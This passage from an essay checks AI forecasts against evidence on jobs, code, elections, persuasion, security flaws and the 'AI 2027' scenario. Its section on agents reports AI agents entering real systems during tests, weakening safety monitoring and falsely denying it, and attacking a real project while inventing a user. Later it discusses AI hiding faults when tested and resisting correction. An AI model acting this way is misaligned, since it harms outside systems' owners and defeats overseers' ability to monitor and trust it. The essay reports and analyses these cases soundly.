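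The other arguments suggest a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The systems Christiano describes behave well while people are watching, so they would pass when tried on small jobs. In "AI 2027", the crucial steps happen inside the company that built the AI, where no hospital has to agree to use it and there are few regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for jobs, which depend on millions of employers, but weaker for a system that is dangerous before it goes on sale.

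Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society eventually, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They advise governments to make society more resilient to failures nobody predicted.

Their point about test scores applies to the takeover arguments too. The recent mathematical results may be weaker evidence of the danger than they seem, because a computer can check a proof, while outwitting a government is an open-ended task with no answer key. The British test is some evidence on the other side, since inventing a person to win an argument has no answer key either. How fast AI improves at open-ended tasks should therefore be a better guide to the risk of a takeover than further proofs.

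## Have the predicted effects on work followed from growing AI abilities?

Predictions about work are easier to check than predictions about catastrophe, because governments and employers regularly track jobs and pay. One of the oldest well-known predictions about modern AI is about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, although The New Republic quotes him adding that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was a trend forecast about how well AI would read scans, while the advice also depended on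 an impact claim, that hospitals would soon want far fewer radiologists.

The forecast of growing AI abilities has come partly true. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 an AI model, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such tools detect only one problem in one kind of image, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that didn't supply the training data.

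A Swedish trial gives much better evidence of what AI can do in ordinary practice. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each image a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Of the cancers found either at screening or in the two years afterwards, screening caught 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. False alarms were equally common in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' screen-reading work fell by 44 percent, mainly because many images no longer needed a second reader.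 The trial tested AI working with radiologists, so it doesn't show that AI alone would outperform them.

The prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete has failed in the United States. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent from the year before, in a survey that included only about 177 radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports a rise of 6.6 percent, based on a larger survey of doctors. Radiology training programmes offered 1,478 posts in 2026, 5 percent more than in 2025, though Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that fewer people applied.

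The much larger increase that people often quote, 55 percent since 2016, is for one hospital group, the Mayo Clinic (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*).

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Hinton's advice depended on at least three linking assumptions, and each of them was wrong or incomplete.

One assumption was that a radiologist's job consists of reading scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading scans and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved the time it takes to read a scan, each case would take 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82 of the time it used to, so the same staff could handle 1/0.82, or about 1.22 times as many cases. Caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, which would more than use up the gain.

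A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. For them, halving reading time would double the number of cases they could handle, and demand for scans would have to double to keep them all busy.

The advice also assumed that the amount of work was fixed. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General read 98 percent more CT scans in the same time, and nobody was laid off. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Mousa sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, which Jevons first described for coal.

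It is less clear how much of the recent growth in demand comes from cheaper or faster scans. Americans are getting older, and more of them have health insurance than in the early 2010s, so demand would have risen anyway. Researchers even disagree about whether demand has risen. In a 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, the Harvard economist David Cutler and colleagues argued that declining use of imaging had let the country manage without more radiologists. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a commentary in which a radiology research institute replied that this claim relied on data ending in 2016, and that patients now wait longer for results. The reply is persuasive on recent demand, though the institute has ties to the profession and therefore an interest in the answer.

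The other assumption was that hospitals could let software work alone once it was good enough. American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a doctor does the final reading. Regulators hold software that works without a doctor to a much higher standard, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover it because one fault could harm thousands of patients.

A company in China shows what can happen when these conditions are different. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, studied iKang, which sells annual health checks, mostly to employers. It had more than 150 branches, each with about two radiologists who did little but read scans. iKang had AI read every image first, which roughly halved the reading time. It also moved most of the remaining work to 16 regional centres. It cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 while reading about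 the same number of images. Halving the reading time would alone have cut the number needed to about 200, so the rest of the cut probably came from pooling work between branches and keeping the best people. Those who stayed were generally the more experienced.

This is one company, and some of the 240 may have found work elsewhere. Still, Hinton's reasoning held where the job was mostly reading scans, the number of scans stayed the same, and local rules required little more than a radiologist on site at some branches.

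Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim fits what has happened since, but it doesn't justify his advice. Training a radiologist takes five or six years after medical school, so someone who ignored him in 2016 has been in a well-paid job since about 2022. The doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. If many people did, the forecast contributed to the shortage that has raised radiologists' pay.

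### How much code does AI write?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. His forecast was about the share of code written by AI and did not directly address how many programmers would be employed, but Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported the predicted change as one that could kill thousands of jobs.

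For code in general, Amodei was too early. The six months ended in September 2025, around the time AI was writing half of Google's new code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that this had risen to 75 percent by April 2026 and that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Developers in a survey covered by Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) estimated the industry-wide share at 47 percent.

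Amodei was closer to the truth about his own company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubts that even Anthropic had reached 90 percent seven months after the forecast. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool put the figure at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). In June the company said that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the new code added to its products, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). The two figures probably count different things, but by either one AI was writing most of the company's code about a year after the forecast.

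A high share of AI-written code is compatible with any number of programmers. If people write *h* lines and AI's share of the total is *s*, the total is

h / (1 − s)

AI could write 90 percent of all code while people wrote as much as before, if there were enough demand for ten times as much software. Amodei has since made a similar point, in remarks quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic CEO says 90% of code written by teams at the company*. He said that a company where AI writes that much of the code usually needs just as many engineers, and might need more, because they can concentrate on the hardest tenth of the work and on supervising the AI.

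### Junior developers and entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei made a second forecast, this time about AI's effects, warning that it could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He has more recently argued that AI may also expand some kinds of work.

The best evidence for his warning comes from payroll records. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from ADP, which processes payroll for millions of American workers, to compare jobs in which AI could do many of the tasks with jobs in which it could do few. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the jobs most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. The number of software developers in that age group fell by nearly a fifth from its peak, while employment of older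 developers held steady or grew.

Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found something similar that year in the work histories of people at 285,000 American firms. After early 2023, junior employment fell at firms that had advertised for staff to integrate AI, compared with firms that had not. Most of the drop came from slower hiring, and senior employment kept growing.

In a 2025 study in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had made almost no difference to either two years after ChatGPT appeared, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

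These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish study mainly followed people who already had jobs. A firm can stop hiring graduates without cutting anyone's pay or hours, so such a study could easily miss the change. AI's effects on work may also be different in Denmark.

It is harder to tell whether AI caused the American decline, which began when ChatGPT was new and could do little of a programmer's job. Interest rates had risen steeply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which rules out causes that affect the whole firm equally. But a firm that is short of money may stop hiring juniors first, with or without AI. Lichtinger and Hosseini's study has a related problem, because firms that adopt AI early differ from other firms in many ways.

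AI is probably responsible for some of the decline, but nobody has shown how much. All three studies use data from before AI wrote most of the code at companies such as Google and Anthropic, so they may understate AI's effect today.

### What the national figures can show

If AI were already transforming work, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that it was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, which is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years. This figure isn't evidence that AI has raised productivity, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Productivity growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next, so a contribution from AI of a few tenths of a point wouldn't be visible. Companies may also still lack the complements they need to benefit from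 AI, as factories once did with electricity.

Employees' pay came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A falling share is what people who expect AI to shift income from workers to owners predict, but the share has been falling, with interruptions, for most of the time since 1970, when it was about 58 percent, so AI can explain only the latest part of the decline. Even that part may have little to do with AI replacing workers, because the companies that sell chips and computing power are making very large profits from the AI boom, and those profits lower pay's share of income even if nobody loses a job.

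Undergraduate enrolment in US computing programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard. AI is a likely cause, since students have heard for years that it will take coding jobs. But enrolment reflects what students expect, and they can be wrong. After the dot-com crash in 2000, the number of new computer science students in the United States fell by about half for reasons unrelated to AI, then later recovered. If students are wrong now, employers could face a shortage of programmers around 2030, much as hospitals are short of radiologists today.

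### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists who doubt that AI will destroy jobs often cite the example of bank tellers, which the economist James Bessen made well known in 2015. American banks had installed about 400,000 cash machines by 2010, but the number of tellers had not fallen. Between 1988 and 2004, the average city branch went from 20 tellers to 13. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number in cities rose by 43 percent. The new branches made up for most of the loss, leaving about 18.6 tellers (13 × 1.43) for every 20 at the start. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling the bank's services.

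Cash machines were only one reason banks opened new branches. A 1994 law had also made it much easier for them to open branches in other states. The number of tellers eventually fell, from about 600,000 in 2007 to about 350,000 in 2023. As customers began to bank on their phones, fewer needed a branch, and banks closed thousands.

Cash machines arrived in the United States in 1969. Someone who predicted then that machines would replace tellers would have looked wrong for almost forty years, and would also have been wrong about how it would happen. Cash machines took over one of the teller's tasks but left branches useful. Banking by phone later removed much of the reason to have a branch.

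Radiology could follow the same course. An AI tool that finds lung nodules is like a cash machine, because it takes over one task and leaves the rest of the job. Software that could interpret any scan, and that insurers and regulators allowed to sign the report, would be more like the phone. Mousa accepts that a sharp increase in AI's abilities could change her conclusion. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) makes the same distinction about work in general, and suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves, as was true of tellers for a long time.

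### Which effects have arrived?

The prediction that American hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists has failed, and a forecaster who now says it was just early should give a new date. The prediction that AI would write most of the code at leading software companies has come true, a little late. AI has also had smaller effects on jobs at particular companies, such as iKang. Hiring of junior developers has weakened too, at least in the United States, although it is uncertain how much of this is due to AI.

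It is too early to judge the warning about entry-level office jobs, which runs until 2030, or to say whether AI will noticeably change productivity and workers' share of income. If firms meanwhile start hiring junior developers again while AI's share of the code keeps rising, interest rates and the pandemic hiring spree were probably the main causes of the slump in junior hiring. AI becomes the more likely explanation if that hiring stays low through a period of cheap borrowing and strong growth.

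## Have the predicted harms followed from growing AI abilities?

Deception, hacking and loss of control are harder to track than jobs, because nobody reports on them as regularly as they do on pay, and the people responsible often have a reason to hide them. But there is now enough evidence to compare AI's abilities with four predicted harms: faked media in elections, mass persuasion, attacks on software, and AI agents acting against their developers' wishes.

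### Faked media in elections

Nearly half of the world's people could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called false information the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, quotes a warning of "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites a large survey in which 86 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

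The forecast behind these warnings, that almost anyone would be able to make a convincing fake, was right. That same month, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A street magician in New Orleans had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

The impact claim did much worse, judging by three counts from 2024.

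- The Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the European elections. Vice's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* adds that they mainly reached people who already agreed with them.
- The News Literacy Project collected more than 1,000 examples of misinformation about the American presidential election. Only 6 percent involved AI, as Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Had Little Impact on 2024 Elections Because They Aren't Very Good* reports.
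- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went through 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In 39 of them nobody was trying to deceive. They estimated that making each of the other 39 without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were partly judging their own prediction. But the other two counts support the same conclusion.

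A liar's main problem is finding people who will notice a lie and believe it. Forecasters who warned about fakes assumed instead that lies had been scarce because good fakes were hard to make. But a crude trick, such as slowing down a video so that a politician seems to slur her words, works well enough on viewers who already dislike her. AI made fakes easier to produce, but it didn't give liars a larger audience willing to believe them.

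All three reviews counted fakes without measuring their effect on votes, so they can't rule out small effects. *Don't Panic Yet* cites better evidence from ordinary political advertising, an experiment that exposed 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. If hundreds of professional ads barely move people, a few fakes probably won't either. Punishment may also have deterred imitators. The consultant who ordered the Biden calls faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the tactic.

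The American midterm elections of 2026 were a harder test, because campaigns used AI far more. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, knew of 33 AI-made ads in May. By early September it had found at least 164, costing just under $80 million, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In October the total reached 220 ads costing more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Some of that increase may have come from the project searching harder, though it thinks it still missed many ads.

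Political ads made with AI did not sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, one of the candidates targeted most by fakes, won his Senate race in Texas, but his win is weak evidence by itself, since nobody knows how many votes he lost to the fakes.

Two other harms don't show up in counts of fake ads. First, politicians can dismiss genuine footage as fake. The law professor Nathaniel Persily considers this the main danger, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Second, fakes can appear in a trusted source such as a local paper, where readers may well believe claims they would ignore in a stranger's post. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets,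 some of which published them. OpenAI says it detected and stopped the operation (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

### How well does AI persuade people?

Unlike a faked video, a chatbot can argue with each voter individually. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI does this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

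The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

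AI seems to persuade people better than human debaters do mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

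Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

In all these experiments, though, the researchers arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday use. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the researchers divided them at random into three groups:

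- For eight weeks, the *covert* group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- The *open* group kept the normal chatbot for those eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view.
- The *control* group kept the normal chatbot and never heard the argument.

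The single open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the shifts were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary).

Both studies can be right because they measure different stages. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what AI can do once somebody is listening. Velez and colleagues measured something closer to deployment, where most people ask about recipes or work. Their covert chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics.

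Limited reach explains only part of the gap, however. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came through them, the average effect on each was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

standard deviations. Reaching everybody would therefore have doubled the effect, but left it at less than a fifth of the 0.36 from an open conversation. The message itself was also weaker. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

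People answered the questions right after the open conversation, which makes it look more effective than it should. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded by the same proportion, only about 3 points would remain.

A company that tried harder to sway users through its chatbot would risk losing their trust. Users found even the restrained covert chatbot slightly more biased, and they were less willing to keep using it. Chatbots also have few chances to influence voters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

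Neither study measured votes or tested what happens when both sides of a campaign use AI, when a company trains its model to persuade, or when someone has trusted an assistant for years. Both also concern the average person, whereas some of the takeover arguments require only that an AI persuade a few people, such as the engineers who decide whether to shut it down. The experiments with long, direct conversations are more relevant to those arguments, and their results are less reassuring. A 1-point shift would also be enough to decide a close election, though Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues.

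### Do more known software flaws mean more attacks?

AI has become very good at finding security flaws in software. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 of them in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to the security firm VulnCheck. The firm attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, Clubic reported in "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (November 2026).

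It would be a mistake to take comfort from the steady percentage. With a round 50,000 flaws in 2025, which is slightly too high, the numbers exploited are

2025: 50,000 × 0.014 = 700

2026: 100,000 × 0.014 = 1,400

So attackers exploited about twice as many flaws. The figure for 2026 will probably rise further, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded this autumn.

The doubling of recorded flaws is not itself a harm. Most of these flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, and finding one is the first step towards fixing it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone. Whether the surge makes people safer depends on whether defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and the evidence on this is worrying. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck, in a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, counted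 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Many of those reports may be too recent for anyone to have dealt with them, but volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software and can't work as fast as an AI.

The number of exploited flaws is also a weak measure of damage, since one flaw may let criminals into a single office and another into thousands of hospitals. Direct measures of damage are poor and can move in opposite directions. In 2024, losses from internet crime reported to the FBI rose by a third to $16.6 billion, while the ransom payments traced by the research firm Chainalysis fell by about a third to $814 million. Most of the FBI's total comes from fraud that needs no software flaw. Neither figure covers 2026, so they can't show whether the surge in discoveries has made attacks more costly.

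### Agents that broke out of their limits

In 2026, several developers reported that AI agents had entered other people's computer systems against their developers' wishes. Until recently, this was a standard example of a speculative risk.

"An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

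OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. OpenAI later described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. The company said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

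A mistaken belief that they were in a simulation may not fully excuse the Claude models in Anthropic's four cases. In "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) describes replaying the test in which an agent running Claude had attacked a real software project and invented a user to defend its code. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

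These reports show that capable agents sometimes do serious things that nobody wanted, and that understanding what people want doesn't guarantee good behaviour. They also make the warnings about weak oversight more credible, since an agent that weakens monitoring makes its later mistakes harder to catch.

These accidents are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. The known damage was small, and most of the agents seem to have been overzealous about a task and showed no sign of planning to gain lasting power. In the British test, the institute had deliberately turned off some safeguards. Joseph Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and his fifth requires people to lose power permanently. Reckless agents would probably have caused accidents like these whether or not a takeover is likely, so the accidents should raise estimates of the chance of a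 takeover only modestly, though people who had thought such behaviour impossible have more to reconsider.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. OpenAI's 19 cases come from an unknown number of runs, and a list like this leaves out whatever nobody noticed. The British institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work.

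Narayanan and Kapoor expected dangerous systems to fail at small jobs before anyone trusted them with large ones. The incidents partly support this, since the failures came early, did little damage and became public. But people can learn only from failures they hear about, and a three-month delay in telling the Australian government is long when agents improve every few months.

### How accurate has "AI 2027" been so far?

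"AI 2027" is a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence and perhaps extinction, and it contains enough dated predictions to be scored. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, began scoring them in early 2026 with *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality (12 / 0.65).

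*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts progress at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace when it groups predictions by category. When each prediction counts separately, the mean is 75 percent and the median 84, though the paper describes these figures as a worse guide. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the story's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, instead of within 2027. The paper forecasts that slower growth in computing power and staff will delay it further, before accounting for any help from AI itself.

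Someone with no connection to the authors runs the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which gives each prediction one of six labels, such as "ahead", "behind" or "not yet testable", and lists the evidence that would change it. AI agents collect the evidence, and the owner approves every change of label. The owner has begun updating the tracker more often because events seem to be speeding up, so a grade based on 2025 may already be out of date.

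The pace figures mostly describe AI's capabilities and the money and computing power behind them. The scenario's capability predictions for 2025 were somewhat too fast. Few of its predicted harms can be checked yet, because it puts its disasters in 2027 and later. For late 2026 it predicted turmoil in the job market for junior programmers. Hiring has weakened, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Agents also broke into outside systems in 2026, which the scenario did not predict. One partly correct prediction and one missed problem are far too little evidence to test the links it draws between superintelligence and disaster.

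### The four harms side by side

| Capability forecast | Impact claim | What people have observed | How good the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost anyone can make convincing fakes | Fakes will swing elections | Heavy use in 2026, but no known case of a changed result | Fair: several counts of fakes, little on votes |
| AI can out-argue skilled people | Chatbots will shift public opinion on a large scale | Large but fading shifts after direct conversations, about 1 point from covert argument | Good on opinions, from randomised experiments; none on votes |
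| AI can find software flaws quickly | Attacks will do far more damage | About twice as many exploited flaws | Fair on exploitation, poor on damage |
| AI agents can carry out long tasks alone | People will lose control of them, perhaps for good | Break-ins and weakened monitoring, with little known harm | Good that it happened, poor on how often, very weak on catastrophe |

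## How much should past failed alarms lower the estimated risk from AI?

Direct evidence about an AI catastrophe is scarce, so many people judge the risk by how earlier warnings turned out. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich and predicts that "history will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich." In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics," along with the population bomb and peak oil. In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) likens AI warnings to *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, which also predicted catastrophe by extrapolating exponential growth.

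Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier warnings of disaster also started from a real trend.
2. The predicted disasters did not follow.
3. Warnings about AI belong to the same class.
4. So an AI disaster is unlikely.

### Did the earlier disasters really fail to happen?

The first premise is true of Ehrlich and Y2K, but not of von Foerster, whose population curve was wrong. The second premise has more exceptions than its supporters acknowledge, including two in Lewis's own article.

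One prediction made in 2019 was that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis counts it as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but that figure includes only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021 alone. The prediction was close, and the pandemic began within about a year of it.

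The other exception is nuclear war, which Lewis accepts as a real threat to humanity's existence. Arsenals grew, as forecasters had predicted, but the war never happened. Lewis credits the dismantling of weapons with reducing the danger, and he doesn't conclude that the warnings were foolish. By the same reasoning, the absence of a disaster can't show that any other warning was false.

Recht includes climate activists in his list of doomsayers, though with some sympathy. But climate models have forecast temperature well, so a warning based on computers and a rising curve can be right.

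Some versions of the argument rely on a single example. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI with old fears of coffee. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objects on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that such a case proves only that a warning can be wrong. Showing more than that requires knowing what share of warnings failed, and nobody has collected a fair sample from which to calculate it.

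### Which past cases resemble AI?

The third premise is about choosing a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case.

The broadest class of past alarms contains every forecast of doom, including religious ones. Every forecast of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong, but even this record doesn't justify a probability of zero. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that the next forecast comes true after *n* failures is 1/(n + 2), which is about 1 percent after 100 failures. The rule treats all the forecasts as equally credible, though, and a preacher who works out a date from scripture has very different evidence from a chemist who measures chlorine.

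A narrower class contains only warnings that many relevant experts supported. *Memetic Judo #1* includes a list of four by Will Petillo. He considers the Malthusian crisis a false alarm, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war real dangers that people averted or mostly averted. He concludes that such warnings usually describe actual threats to human existence. This conclusion is too strong, because he wrote the list from memory and it is doubtful that ozone loss could have killed everyone.

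A fuller list would include gene splicing. In 1974 the biologists developing it called for a pause in some experiments because they feared creating dangerous organisms. The experiments resumed under safety rules, which governments later relaxed, and the feared accidents have not happened. This case favours the sceptics, and it resembles AI in that the people building the technology gave the warning.

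Sceptics also cite old predictions about AI itself. The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of progress in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. But Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such predictions to their sources, found that later writers often exaggerated the early hype. Marvin Minsky, for instance, denied making a much-quoted forecast that a magazine attributed to him. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, the largest group, 42 percent, thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away (after 2022). The failed predictions were about how fast AI would improve, so they are not evidence about what capable AI would do to people.

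People who worry about AI often prefer a third class, in which one agent gains power over others. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, worried participants pointed out that many large mammals became extinct after humans arrived on their continents. Africa lost far fewer than Australia or the Americas, possibly because African animals had evolved alongside people and had time to adapt. But people build and train AI and have a way to switch it off, whereas the mammals had no such control over humans. Using this class also means assuming that AI will pursue its own goals, which is a large part of the disagreement between the two sides.

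Each reference class resembles AI in some way, but none is close enough to settle the question. One participant in the study wrote that "Different reference classes point to different priors", meaning different starting probabilities, and that this should cast doubt on extremely confident priors. That seems right, and it applies to confident doomsayers as well as confident sceptics.

### Would people adapt to AI as they did before?

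The old alarms failed for particular reasons, so they are good evidence about AI only where those reasons still apply.

AI differs from past alarms in speed, so a response that was fast enough for population growth could be much too slow for AI, although AI might also help people respond faster. The cases may also differ in whether people can see small harms before large ones. With AI they often have so far, as with the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. This favours the sceptics, but an AI system that can tell when it is being tested may hide its faults.

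AI would differ most from the subjects of past failed alarms if it worked against attempts to correct it, as Joseph Carlsmith fears. The 2026 incidents are only weak evidence that it does, so this is still mostly a hypothesis.

The record of failed alarms is better evidence about jobs and faked media, where millions of people can notice a problem and adjust, than about a takeover. A sceptic can fairly answer that every alarmist has had reasons why people wouldn't adapt this time. Ehrlich had several sensible ones, so even reasons that seem sensible need to be tested.

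### Forecasts or company plans?

Recht also argues that scenarios such as "AI 2027" are "design documents, not forecasts." He says they were assembled from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors, and that companies are now spending trillions of dollars to carry them out.

If he is right, it isn't very impressive when such a scenario gets AI's progress right, because the companies may simply have kept to their plans. But his point also weakens the comparison with Ehrlich, because nobody in 1968 was trying to cause a famine, while some of the world's richest companies are trying to build the systems people are warning about. A plan with that much money behind it is more likely to be carried out than an extrapolated trend is to continue.

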